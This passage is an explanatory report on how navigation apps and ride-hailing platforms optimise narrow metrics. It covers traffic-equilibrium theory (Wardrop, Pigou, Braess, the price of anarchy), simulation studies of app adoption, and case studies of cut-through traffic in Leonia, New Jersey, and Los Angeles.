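# Navigation apps and ride-hailing platforms as evidence about overseeing system-level optimisers

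## What do these systems optimise, and what do they leave out?

A navigation app works out a driver's route and revises it as traffic changes. Examples include Google Maps, Waze, Apple Maps and, in China, Baidu Maps. A ride-hailing platform, such as Uber or Lyft, takes requests from passengers, finds a driver for each and sets the fare. Google Maps has shown traffic since 2007 and Uber carried its first passengers in 2010, so both kinds of software have a long public record.

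Navigation apps and ride-hailing platforms are both system-level optimisers. Such a system makes automated choices to improve a measured quantity and, in doing so, shapes the behaviour of a whole shared system, in these cases a city's roads or its taxi labour. Very few system-level optimisers have run for so long where residents, drivers and officials could watch the results, so these two are useful evidence for anyone deciding how to oversee AI systems with wider control.

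An optimiser's objective is the quantity its designers set it to raise or lower. For a nurse driving home, a navigation app's objective is roughly the number of minutes until she arrives. A ride-hailing platform's objective is harder to state, which accounts for most of the difference between the two kinds of system.

### How a navigation app finds a route

The app starts from a graph, which is a set of items and the connections between them. *DuETA* (2022), a paper on arrival-time prediction at Baidu Maps, treats the road network as a directed graph of short road segments, where a connection can run one way only, as a one-way street does. A route usually contains hundreds of segments, and its travel time is the sum of the times on each.

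The main task is finding the *t*'s. According to its developer documentation, Google relies most on aggregated, anonymised data from the phones of people using Google Maps, which it uses to calculate how fast vehicles are moving. Google also uses past traffic patterns, information from transport departments and users' reports of crashes or roadworks.

Live speeds only describe the road now, but a driver needs to know what it will be like in half an hour. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes the forecasting model that Google deployed for this. The model groups road segments of 50 to 100 metres into stretches of about 20 segments, each one or two kilometres long. For each stretch, it forecasts how long a car will take to cross if it enters now or in 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes. Its inputs include live speeds from the past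 34 minutes, in two-minute slices, and average speeds for that time of day and day of the week over the past 17 weeks.

The system times a route one stretch at a time, in order. If the car will take 15 minutes to reach a stretch, the system estimates the time for that stretch by interpolating between its forecasts for 10 and 20 minutes ahead. Google's older models forecast every segment separately and added up the results, which let small errors accumulate. The new model cut the number of badly wrong arrival times in Sydney by more than 40%. That improves accuracy for the app's users, but it doesn't show whether the city's traffic moved any better.

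The forecasts also depend on traffic continuing to follow past patterns. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) reports that worldwide traffic fell by up to half as the first pandemic lockdowns began, and that Google had to change its models to favour patterns from the previous two to four weeks over older ones.

Once every road segment has a travel time, the app can look for the quickest route. The textbook method, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outward from the starting point. It lists the shortest time found so far to each junction it has reached. It then takes the unchecked junction with the shortest time, tests whether going through it gives a shorter time to any neighbouring junction, updates the list and repeats until it comes to the destination. Commercial apps need faster versions, because searching a continent's roads this way would take too long.

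The number on each segment can reflect more than travel time. According to Lau, Google Maps also considers whether a road is paved, how large it is and how direct, and it uses local government data on tolls, speed limits and closures. The search runs the same way whatever the number stands for. Google's researchers relied on this in an experiment published in 2026, when they moved some trips onto other roads by raising the number on selected congested segments.

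During the drive, the app repeats the calculation from the car's current position. If a jam is forming 30 minutes ahead and the app now estimates that another road is faster, it gives the driver a new route.

### How a ride-hailing platform fills a request

Ride-hailing firms keep much of their software secret and change it often, but it works in broadly the same way across the industry. A passenger enters a destination, sees a price and confirms. The platform checks which nearby drivers are idle or about to finish a trip, then solves a small version of the navigation problem to estimate how long each would take to reach the pickup point. Under the simplest rule, it offers the trip to the driver with the shortest pickup time.

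A platform can often do better by holding requests for a few seconds and assigning them together. Suppose Ana and Ben ask for cars at almost the same moment. One driver is 2 minutes from Ana and 3 from Ben. Another is 3 minutes from Ana and 9 from Ben. If the platform handles Ana's request first and gives her the nearest car, she waits 2 minutes and Ben waits 9, for a total of 11. If it swaps the drivers, each passenger waits 3 minutes and the total is 6. Ana waits one minute longer so that Ben can wait six minutes less, and she will never know it. With hundreds of passengers, the software solves a larger version of the same problem. Among all the ways of pairing each request with at most one driver, it picks the one with the lowest total, perhaps after weighting for things like the chance that a driver will decline.

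Matching is limited to the cars and requests that exist, so platforms also try to influence both. Fares are usually based on a trip's expected time and distance, and many platforms raise them in areas where requests exceed available drivers, which the industry calls surge pricing. A higher fare deters some passengers immediately and may attract drivers more slowly. Most drivers can wait where they like, so the platform cannot order an empty car across town. Instead, it makes repositioning offers, such as a map that colours the busy districts, a message that a concert is about to end, or a bonus for trips that begin in a certain zone.

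Managers judge all this by market-wide numbers such as passengers' average waiting time, completed trips, revenue and the utilisation rate, which is the share of drivers' logged-in time spent carrying passengers. A driver who is logged in for ten hours and carries passengers for six has a rate of 60%. Uber's *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) list better utilisation for drivers and couriers among the benefits of several new products.

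These numbers can conflict. An idle driver nearby lowers the utilisation rate but shortens the next passenger's wait. Where the platform doesn't pay for idle time, the driver bears the cost of that shorter wait.

### One user's trip or a market's totals

No navigation app would treat two drivers as the platform treated Ana and Ben. Each driver gets the best route the software can find for that driver, and the effect of giving many others the same advice matters only to the extent that the forecast includes the traffic they cause. Traffic equilibrium theory explains why this can leave everyone slower. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, July 2026) is a strong source on what the products do, since both authors are engineers at Google Research. It reports that routing for the individual vehicle is standard in all the top navigation products, while system-wide optimisation of routing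 is "not yet present".

A ride-hailing platform optimises aggregates of its own business, not of the city. In Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), the finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, told investors that the company aims for pricing that maximises "durable engagement, marketplace health, and long-term profit dollars". Only the last has an obvious unit, but none of them describes a single trip, and the company acts on them market by market. When Brazil had too few drivers in the spring of 2026, particularly for cheap motorcycle rides, Uber began moving money from attracting customers to attracting drivers. In Los Angeles and San Francisco, which were among the US markets where its prices fell most, it reported that trips grew faster than in the rest of the country. Navigation firms make no comparable decision about how many cars should be on a city's roads at a given time.

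A navigation app affects traffic as a whole because so many people use it. Lau reported that in 2020 people drove more than 1 billion kilometres a day with Google Maps, across more than 220 countries and territories. In October 2024 Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that the app had passed 2 billion monthly users, according to VOI's *Google Maps Has Achieved 2 Billion Monthly Users*. Not all of these users drive, but a small share of them is enough to fill a side street.

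Uber's figures are more recent. In the third quarter of 2026 it handled 4.1 billion trips, about 45 million a day, and its 215 million monthly customers spent $59.8 billion, according to *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of the company's filing with the US securities regulator. In the second quarter, Uber counted 10.2 million drivers and couriers, who together earned over $25 billion. These totals include meals and groceries as well as passengers. The Morningstar analyst Szumski (2026) noted in *Uber Earnings* that delivery bookings had come within $1 billion of bookings for rides.

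### What the measured quantities miss

A computer can only optimise what it can measure. What people want is often hard to measure, so designers use a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Estimated travel time is an obvious example. Most drivers want to arrive soon, but some will accept five more minutes to avoid a toll or a difficult right turn. Google has tried to capture such preferences with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers them from the choices people make. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the company trained a 360-million-parameter model on routes Maps users had driven, accounting for tolls, road conditions and personal taste as well as time. The model suggested routes 16 to 24% more accurately than Google's existing, well-tuned method, and it would have had much less to learn if drivers cared only about time.

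Improving a system's proxy for the driver's wishes does not make it account for externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who take no part in the choice that causes them. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* quotes an example from the transport researcher Jane Macfarlane. A small road meets a larger one at a stop sign, which works well because the larger road is quiet and gaps in the traffic are frequent. When apps start sending cars along the larger road, those gaps close up. The drivers on the larger road still have an excellent trip, but the people at the stop sign have to wait, and the queue behind them backs up into neighbouring streets.

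Macfarlane's wider complaint is that the apps ignore whether residential streets can absorb the traffic. She argues from her expertise in how roads work, not from measurements, but Google's own list of routing factors gives her some support. The list includes a preference for large, direct roads, which will often keep cars off small streets, but that preference exists because large roads suit the driver. No factor on the list would steer cars away from a quick, paved, open street because children play there.

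The optimiser may also be part of a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data it next acts on. When an app diverts cars from a blocked motorway to a side street, the side street slows down, the phones in those cars report the lower speed, and the app may start sending the next drivers somewhere else. This loop corrects itself, but a slower one may not. Google's forecasting model uses average speeds from the past 17 weeks, so if an app has sent commuters down the same street every weekday for four months, their effect on speeds has become part of the model's baseline for that street.

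People can also change the data on purpose. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems aim at it. An accident report is a fair sign of a blocked road as long as the person filing it has seen an accident. Around 2014, by Macfarlane's account, residents who had noticed that these reports diverted traffic began filing fake ones for their own streets.

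Those residents were trying to stop cut-through traffic, meaning vehicles that use local streets only to bypass a main road. They are one of four groups whose burdens the two kinds of system mostly leave out.

| Who is left out | By which system | What it costs them | What the system registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | Navigation app | Noise, danger and queues from cut-through traffic | How fast cars move on their street |
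| Other road users | Navigation app | Longer waits at junctions and on diverted routes | Slow segments, as a reason to send its own users elsewhere |
| Waiting drivers | Ride-hailing platform | Unpaid time between trips | Short pickup times for passengers |
| Passengers priced out | Ride-hailing platform | A late journey, a worse one or none | A request that ended without a trip |

The four groups all have little power, but some have less than others. A platform needs drivers to keep logging in, and Uber's spending in Brazil suggests that the company notices when they stop. A passenger who sees the fare and closes the app is at least a lost sale, though the record looks the same whether they were going to a party or a hospital. Other road users can install the app for help with their own trips, but this doesn't address the delay that its other users cause them. Residents have no account with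 the company to close. They can affect the route search only by getting their street slowed or closed to through traffic, or by making it appear so in the data.

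## Why can the fastest route for each driver slow everyone down?

A car that joins a busy road delays the cars around it. Neither the driver nor the driver's navigation app accounts for this delay, which is an externality. In 1952 the British traffic researcher John Wardrop defined two traffic patterns, one in which each driver takes the route that is fastest for them and one in which drivers' total travel time is as low as possible. Most research on how apps affect traffic starts from these two patterns.

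### Wardrop's two patterns

Suppose that *f* cars an hour use a road and that each takes *t*(*f*) minutes to cross it, a time that rises with traffic. Traffic is at user equilibrium when no driver can save time by changing route while everyone else keeps theirs. All the routes in use between the same two places then take equally long, and no unused route is faster, because otherwise somebody would switch.

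The system optimum is the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time over all drivers. To get the total, multiply the flow on each road by the time it takes to cross, and add up the roads:

total travel time = Σ *f* × *t*(*f*)

One more car raises a road's contribution to this total by its marginal cost:

marginal cost = *t*(*f*) + *f* × *t*′(*f*)

Here *t*′(*f*) is the extra time that one more car adds to each crossing. The new driver spends *t*(*f*) on the road and adds *f* × *t*′(*f*) to the other drivers' total travel time. Drivers compare routes by *t*(*f*) alone, but at the system optimum one more car would add the same amount of time, counting both its own trip and the delay to others, on every route in use.

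The part that drivers leave out can be large. Cabannes (2022), in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, a doctoral thesis from Berkeley, uses a standard formula that the US Bureau of Public Roads suggested in 1964:

*t*(*f*) = *t*₀ × (1 + 0.15 × (*f*/*c*)⁴)

The travel time on an empty road is *t*₀, and *c* is the road's hourly capacity. Under this formula, the delay a driver imposes on other people is always four times the congestion delay that driver suffers.

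Martin Beckmann and colleagues showed in 1956 that drivers at user equilibrium together minimise a particular sum of crossing times. The sum is calculated as if cars joined each road one at a time and each met only the traffic already there (in symbols, the integral of *t* from zero up to the actual flow, added over all roads). It leaves out the delay that each new car causes to the cars before it, so self-interested drivers together act like an optimiser with the wrong objective.

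### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou gave an early example in 1920. In the usual modern version, 1,000 drivers travel from one town to another. A wide, roundabout road always takes an hour. A direct but narrow road takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it. The narrow road never takes longer than an hour, so nobody gains by choosing the wide one. At user equilibrium, all 1,000 drivers take the narrow road and each trip takes an hour.

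If half of the drivers are sent along the wide road instead, those 500 still take an hour, so they are no worse off, while the 500 on the narrow road take 30 minutes. The average drops to 45 minutes. No other split does better, because when a share *x* of the drivers takes the narrow road, the average is *x* × *x* + (1 − *x*) × 1 hours, which is lowest when *x* is one half.

This arrangement won't last, because a driver on the wide road can save half an hour by switching to the narrow one. The switch adds only 3.6 seconds to the journey of each driver already there, but across 500 drivers that comes to 30 minutes, which cancels the saving. Every driver who switches after that delays others by more time in total than they save, but still has a reason to switch.

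### Braess's shortcut

In Pigou's example, the drivers fail to use a good road. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a new road can make everyone's journey take longer.

In a common version of his network, 4,000 cars travel from Start to End through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes one minute per 100 cars on it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes. The two routes are equally good, so the cars split evenly, and each driver spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, 65 in all.

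The city then opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to try it uses it to take both narrow roads and arrives in 40 minutes. Other drivers copy this route, and the narrow roads fill up. Once all 4,000 drivers use the shortcut, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the whole trip takes 80. No driver switches back to a wide road, because that trip would take 85 minutes.

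If only 500 cars took the shortcut, it would help slightly, bringing the average trip to just under 65 minutes. But those 500 drivers would arrive in 45 minutes and the other 3,500 in 67.5, so each of the others would have good reason to take the shortcut too.

Braess' paradox can occur even when drivers are better informed. In *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) simulated individual vehicles whose drivers chose routes using either their own past trips or information like that from a navigation app, and found that the paradox could occur in both cases. Better information helps drivers find the shortcut, and taking it is the right choice for each of them individually.

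### How much time selfish routing can waste

The price of anarchy is the total travel time at user equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. For Pigou's roads it is 60/45, or 4/3. The computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it cannot exceed 4/3 in a network of any size or layout, provided that the time on each road is a fixed amount plus a multiple of its traffic, each driver is a negligible part of the flow, and the number of trips stays the same.

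Real roads don't meet the condition on travel times, because delay rises slowly at first and then steeply. In *Routing Games in the Wild*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) give the limit as about 1.626 when travel time depends on the square of the flow and about 2.151 when it depends on the fourth power, as in the 1964 formula. They estimate that Singapore would lose about 730,000 working hours a day if the ratio rose from 4/3 to 2.151. These limits are worst cases, and a low ratio doesn't always mean that traffic is flowing well. In extremely heavy traffic, the ratio approaches 1 because every route is jammed and rerouting drivers wouldn't help much.

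The theory also assumes that people find their quickest route. Monnot and colleagues tested this with sensors that thousands of Singapore students carried to school. They compared students who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time, using the same means of transport. Students who were not the fastest in their group typically took 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes. Habit may explain some of this, since 94% of the students who stuck to one means of transport also stuck to one route. Many of the students took buses and trains, so the figures describe drivers only roughly, but they suggest that ordinary travel is some way from user equilibrium and that apps can close the gap.

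### When some drivers have an app

Researchers model app use by dividing drivers into those who know current travel times and those who don't, then raising the informed share. In a 2016 model by Jérôme Thai, Nicolas Laurent-Brouty and Alexandre Bayen, the uninformed drivers knew small roads poorly. As more drivers in the model got apps, congestion eased on major roads and traffic grew on secondary roads.

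Cabannes, a student of Bayen's, assumed that drivers without an app follow the road signs. He measured the distance from equilibrium as the time an average driver could save by switching route alone, and proved that this saving only shrinks as the share of drivers with apps rises, reaching zero by the time everybody has one. On a test network with a motorway and two smaller roads, which carried 20,000 cars an hour, it reached zero when just 18% of drivers had apps. In his model of Los Angeles, app users going from near Compton to just north of Burbank nearly all took the same shortcut until about 35% of drivers had apps, by which point it was no faster than the other routes.

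Being closer to equilibrium doesn't mean getting home sooner. Cabannes showed this on a Braess network with 100 cars, where the only thing he varied was what drivers without the app knew. His travel-time formulas give these journey times, in arbitrary units:

| What drivers without the app know | Nobody has the app | First driver to get it | Half or more have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the route over the shortcut | 4.25 | 4.00 | 3.75 |
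| Every road except the shortcut | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.75 |

Traffic ends up the same in both rows, so whether apps helped depends only on what drivers did before. In the lower row, the first driver to get the app gains a quarter of a unit. Once half of drivers have it, all drivers, with or without the app, are a quarter of a unit worse off than at the start. No driver would get home faster by deleting it.

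Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, worked out which networks allow this. In their model, each group of drivers knows some of the roads, and the paradox occurs when a group learns of more roads and its own journeys get longer. A network is immune only if it consists of sections joined end to end, where every route through a section has at least one road to itself. Few real networks look like that, so Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. They prove that some set of travel times would produce it in any other network, but not how often real travel times do. They also show that the worst-case price of anarchy is no higher when drivers know different roads, so the 4/3 limit still holds under the same conditions.

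### Late information and full roads

All these models describe traffic after it has settled, but live advice may stop it from settling. *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas*, a 1997 paper, explains how. If one of two identical routes happens to be busier, software that looks for the faster route sends every trip it can to the quieter one, which then becomes the busier one. At the next update, it sends them all back. Traffic in the Dallas simulation swung like this even though the software distorted travel times separately for each trip, by up to 30%. The swings were much stronger without the distortion.

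Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, found something similar in a mathematical model where drivers use live data to reconsider their route at every junction. The model has a user equilibrium, but traffic doesn't necessarily settle there, and congestion on two parallel highways can oscillate indefinitely. They propose limiting how fast drivers react, for instance by controlling how often the app updates its advice. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) attributes swings between two routes to delays in the information, and suggests averaging travel times over a longer period or withholding them from some drivers. Either change would give some users worse information to benefit traffic as a whole, and it would be hard to persuade them to accept that.

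Forecasts ought to help too, provided they include the effect of the advice. Cabannes simulated individual vehicles along the I-210 motorway near Los Angeles, with travel times updated every minute but no forecast. As he raised the share of app users on one particular trip from 10% to 90%, travel times on the competing routes became more similar. But above 30%, the predictions became less accurate because the simulated app did not account for the traffic its own advice would cause. Google's forecasts may reduce this problem in practice.

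Even when traffic settles into a stable pattern, that pattern can be inefficient. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) adds a limit on how many cars can enter a road, which the earlier models lacked. In its example, a short one-lane route can take 900 cars an hour and a longer two-lane route can take 1,800. Without information, two-thirds of drivers choose the two-lane route. The routes have room for all the traffic when 2,100 cars arrive an hour, but once around 15% of drivers are informed and follow the advice closely, more drivers want the short route than can enter it.

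The rest of the drivers queue on the access road, which leads to both routes. The short route still moves well, so it remains the faster choice and the advice doesn't change. At 1,500 cars an hour no queue forms, and the average journey is shortest when about 27% of drivers are informed. The model doesn't limit the queue's length, so the queue can grow forever. In a more detailed simulation of the same roads, the queue levelled off, but the short route still filled up and the access road still became more crowded.

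### The case that guidance helps

None of this shows that apps make traffic worse in a typical city. The best-known estimate of their benefits comes from Google. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Cabannes and colleagues simulated Salt Lake City and found that drivers who followed Google Maps cut their travel time by 6.5% and their CO2 emissions by 1.7%. Cabannes, whose thesis is one of the fullest accounts of the problems apps can cause, was on leave at Google at the time.

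The simulation covered 45,000 road segments from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on a day in December 2020, with between 82,500 and 137,000 trips an hour. In the baseline, cars followed routes that Google had observed in the location records of people who share them. In the second run, the researchers picked cars at random, one for each navigation request Google Maps received in that period, and gave each the route that was fastest when it set off. The other cars kept their baseline routes. Among the selected cars whose route changed, travel time fell by 12.5% and emissions by 3.4% compared with the baseline.

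Some of the choices make the result cautious. Many people in the location records were presumably already using an app, so the baseline includes some of the benefit. The simulated cars also couldn't change route mid-trip, which real app users can do. The rerouted cars all shared the roads in the second run, so the 6.5% already accounts for the delays they caused each other.

The simulated trip times differed from real ones by about 17% off-peak and 25% at peak. These errors are large compared with a saving of 6.5%, although some of the error should cancel out when both runs use the same model. The researchers also left out trips of more than 20 minutes to avoid overstating the gains. They expected larger savings once traffic recovered from the pandemic. That is plausible, because an app would have more jams to steer drivers around, but heavy traffic is also when drivers following the same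 advice slow each other down.

The largest gap in Arora and colleagues' figures is that they include no travel times for the cars that kept their routes, so they can't show whether Salt Lake City's traffic as a whole got faster. It may well have, since drivers who kept their routes would also have gained if the rerouted cars left crowded roads for empty ones.

Even a detour that saves time for the city as a whole can harm particular places. Suppose it saves 300 drivers two minutes each but makes 60 people at a stop sign wait five minutes longer. Total travel time falls by 300 minutes. If those 60 people all live on the same few streets, they will be delayed every day while the city's average still looks good.

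### Where the traffic goes

More recent simulations follow traffic road by road. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, with between 0 and 100% of drivers following routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random deviations to mimic imperfect knowledge.

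When few drivers followed the apps, traffic spread over slightly more roads than before. Once more than about 25 to 50% of drivers followed them, depending on the city and the service, traffic began to bunch together. When everyone followed them, drivers used 12 to 14% fewer road segments in Florence, 4 to 7% fewer in Milan and 10 to 14% fewer in Rome.

The effect on emissions in heavy traffic varied much more. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom cut CO2 by 19 to 22% at full adoption. In Rome, Google Maps cut emissions most when 40% of drivers followed it, and at high adoption it raised them by up to 2.2% compared with no app use. Bing Maps raised them by up to 9.1%. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the cities differed because the apps sent drivers to main roads that had spare capacity in Milan but were already busy in Rome. TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel use into account, followed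 much the same pattern, which fits the theory because it also optimises one trip at a time.

In all three cities, traffic moved towards motorways and other large roads. These make up about 6% of the network, but their share of emissions rose from 18 to 36% in Florence and from 10 to 26% in Milan. This looks like the opposite of what Thai and Cabannes found, and much of the difference probably comes from the assumptions about drivers without an app. Real drivers surely use a mix of main roads and smaller streets, but Cabannes keeps them on the signposted main roads, so an app can only move them off. In the Italian simulations they spread out over many different streets, and an app concentrates them on the large roads.

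The Italian team also asked the services for routes on future dates, to get advice for typical traffic. Their results therefore leave out the crashes and sudden jams that send drivers looking for a way round. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, by Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, mentions a case from October 2024, when drivers avoiding motorway queues on Google Maps' advice jammed villages in the Italian mountains. An app can favour main roads on most days and still send too many drivers through a village when the motorway is jammed.

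Bunching may matter more in cities with fewer alternative routes. In *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks*, Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) scored trips in 56 cities from 0 to 10, with higher scores for trips that had more routes within 30% of the fastest and less overlap between those routes. About 12.5% of the trips with scores near 0 were among the most congested, compared with 2.2% of those near 10. The study didn't vary app use, and roads differ in other ways too, but identical advice leaves drivers the least room to spread out on trips with few real alternatives.

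### What travel time leaves out

Every model so far measures traffic mainly by travel time, and a few add CO2. A tonne of CO2 does the same damage to the climate wherever a car emits it, but the harm from noise, danger and disturbance depends on who lives beside the road. These models have no term for that.

The omission affects the system optimum as much as user equilibrium. In Pigou's example, the optimum moves 500 drivers to the roundabout road without lengthening any driver's trip, and it would do the same if that road ran past a school. Software that minimised total travel time could treat any quiet street as spare capacity.

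Cabannes separates two meanings of capacity that explain why. Traffic models use the number of cars a road can take before it becomes congested. Planners also consider how much daily traffic it can take before safety, upkeep or residents' quality of life suffers, and a local street can reach that limit long before it becomes congested. Suppose traffic rises from 60 to 300 cars an hour on a street that can carry 600. By the 1964 formula, the drive along it takes less than 1% longer, but a car now passes residents' homes every 12 seconds instead of every minute.

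## What happened on residential streets, and what did towns do?

Complaints about app traffic became common in the mid-2010s, mostly in towns beside a motorway that jams at rush hour. Cabannes analysed 69 newspaper articles about it and found that 39 discussed safety, 23 congestion, and 16 noise or quality of life. The articles are good evidence of what bothered people, but much weaker evidence of how many extra cars came or whether an app had sent them.

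### Leonia closes its side streets

Leonia, New Jersey, is a borough of about 9,000 people, roughly two and a half miles from the George Washington Bridge into New York City. Three exits from Interstate 95 lead into it, so a driver queuing for the bridge can leave the motorway, cross Leonia on Fort Lee Road and rejoin the queue nearer the front. Drivers had used the shortcut for decades, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018), but officials said Waze and similar apps had brought far more of them. When the main roads filled up, the apps sent drivers along the side streets. One woman said she sometimes needed 15 minutes to get out of her driveway.

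The best-known traffic figures came from the mayor, Judah Zeigler. He said in CBS New York's *Out-Of-Town Drivers Banned From Using Leonia As Shortcut To George Washington Bridge* that 4,000 vehicles took Fort Lee Road to the bridge on a normal day, and 12,000 on a day with any trouble at the bridge or on New York's highways. He was comparing good days with bad ones, but others have retold the numbers as a before and after. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare* (2018) says traffic tripled "almost overnight", and Cabannes, also citing Zeigler, gives 4,000 vehicles a day in 2014 and 14,000 in 2017. According to Cabannes, planners design this type of road for fewer than 6,300 vehicles a day, so traffic on the bad days was nearly twice that limit. But the bridge jammed long before navigation apps existed, and Zeigler's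 comparison can't separate the effect of the jam from the effect of the apps.

Zeigler said the borough had talked to Waze and Google for some time and learned that they would stop routing drivers through its streets only if access was restricted. So from 22 January 2018, the council limited about 60 streets to residents and people with a destination in Leonia, from 6 to 10 in the morning and 4 to 9 in the evening. Residents hung yellow tags in their cars. Drivers who broke the rule risked a $200 fine or up to 15 days in jail. Fort Lee Road, the source of the mayor's figures, stayed open.

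On the second morning, the police chief, Thomas Rowe, checked Waze while in bridge traffic and found that it was keeping him on the motorway. He said in Daily Voice's *Leonia Road Closures* that the delay at the bridge was over an hour, yet some streets that were usually packed were empty. This is one official's account of two days, though the shortcut should have been at its busiest then. It doesn't show how much the apps contributed, because officers were also standing at the main cut-throughs, turning back cars without tags. The officers gave out hundreds of warnings but had issued no fines by May.

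People in Englewood, the next town, were less pleased. Olohan reported in *Controversial move to ban bridge traffic draws rebuke* that at a council meeting there, a business owner said her clients now took longer to reach her, and a woman living on the border with Leonia said police had stopped her three times. Zeigler apologised for the "Do Not Enter" signs, which he called menacing, and promised clearer ones.

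People disagreed about where the traffic went. Fort Lee, the town at the foot of the bridge, had warned that the closures might push congestion elsewhere, according to SSTI's *When Waze clogs the streets, can communities close them to outsiders?* (2018). Zeigler said a month later that Fort Lee seemed happy with less traffic on its own streets. Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who commuted through Leonia, said that the closures were sending cars into neighbouring towns. All three had an interest in the answer, and none of their statements included a traffic count.

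Rosa sued eight days after the closures began. In May the state's attorney general, Gurbir Grewal, told legislators that the closures were unlawful and that Leonia had agreed to stop enforcing them, Daily Voice reported. The state joined the case in June, and on 30 August Judge Peter Bariso struck the closures down. Some of the streets met Grand Avenue, a state road, and New Jersey law requires the state's transport commissioner to approve any local traffic rule that affects such a road. CBS News reported that the judge also told Leonia to notify Waze and the other apps, because they still showed the streets as off limits to outsiders. By Grewal's account, Leonia had agreed to stop enforcing the closures almost four months earlier.

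Leonia passed new ordinances in September and began restricting streets again. In October the judge refused to reconsider his ruling. Bariso (2018) wrote in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* that residents were "simply required to leave for work or school a few minutes earlier", and that the many drivers passing through would suffer more if the closures stayed. He compared the harm to each group mainly by travel time. Rowe, however, had defended the closures because the borough's volunteer firefighters had to be able to leave their driveways, and because a vehicle had dragged a woman to her death three years earlier, during 90-minute delays at the bridge.

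The borough did win one ruling, *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020), in which the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division held that the commissioner couldn't reject the new ordinances on their wording alone and had to examine the borough's evidence. She examined it and rejected them again. Leonia was still relying on a 1998 traffic report, and its engineer had not certified the plan. She also found from the state's own counts that drivers leaving the motorway to reach the bridge by local streets did not cause the borough's rush-hour traffic patterns.

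The court upheld her decision in April 2022, in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17*. That finding undercuts the borough's whole case, but the opinion doesn't give the counts or their dates. After four years of litigation, the two sides still disagreed about whether the traffic was there. Police had said in 2018 that more than 2,000 vehicles often came through from just one of the three exits, according to Fox 5 New York's *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*.

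### Steep streets and burning ones in Los Angeles

Sherman Oaks lies on the north side of the Santa Monica Mountains. Drivers who want to avoid a jam on the 405 motorway have little choice but to cross the mountains on a few narrow, winding streets. In January 2015, the Los Angeles Times' *California Commute* reported that on a recent Monday morning, more than two dozen cars were queuing at a red light where one of these streets meets Mulholland Drive, blocking the driveways of more than a dozen houses. Over 150 cars passed in less than an hour. According to Cabannes, planners expect an urban local street to carry fewer than 700 vehicles a day.

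Residents blamed the apps, but the count covered one morning and there was no earlier count to compare it with. The city's transport department received hundreds of complaints about traffic a year, and a spokeswoman said it wasn't clear how many had to do with Waze. She added that it was impossible to tie an increase in traffic to a single cause, since the population had grown and the economy had improved. Waze, which had about 2 million users in the area, said it spread them over many routes and had seen no data suggesting unusually heavy use of any one residential street. Waze could check this against its route records, which residents didn't have.

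Some people in the nearby Hollywood Hills dragged their rubbish bins into the road to slow the cars, an offence that carries a fine of at least $250. The city later put up no-turn signs in Sherman Oaks. Complaints also came from outside the wealthy hillside districts. In Boyle Heights, a woman noticed long lines of expensive cars passing a public housing project and worried about the primary school nearby.

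Baxter Street, in the Echo Park district, was more dangerous. It is one of the steepest streets in the United States, with a 32% gradient, and a driver near the top can't easily see what is coming the other way. Cabannes writes that two streams of morning and evening traffic merge onto Glendale Boulevard, and that the apps directed southbound drivers to turn left up Baxter Street to avoid the bottleneck. In early 2018, residents reported heavy through traffic and crashes, with some cars spinning into their gardens.

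In May 2018 the city made the two blocks on either side of North Alvarado Street one-way, in a pattern that stopped anyone from driving through uphill. Apps have to follow one-way rules, so the change removed the dangerous route without any agreement with Waze or Google. The evidence of a problem consists of crashes and complaints, but a traffic count matters less here because a few unfamiliar drivers an hour are enough to cause crashes on a street like that. Travel-time estimates don't reflect whether a driver can see over the top of a hill.

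A worse omission came to light in December 2017, when the Skirball Fire burned next to the 405 in Bel Air. The Los Angeles police asked drivers to stay off navigation apps, which were directing people onto streets in the burning neighbourhoods because those streets had little traffic. Light traffic is usually a good proxy for a fast route, but during the fire some roads were empty because people had fled. The feedback loop that normally protects an overused street also worked backwards, since the more drivers avoided a road, the better the apps rated it. Somebody had to mark the roads as closed in the software, and the fire could spread faster than officials could update a map. The police warning doesn't show how many drivers the apps sent towards the fire.

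### Fremont slows its own shortcut

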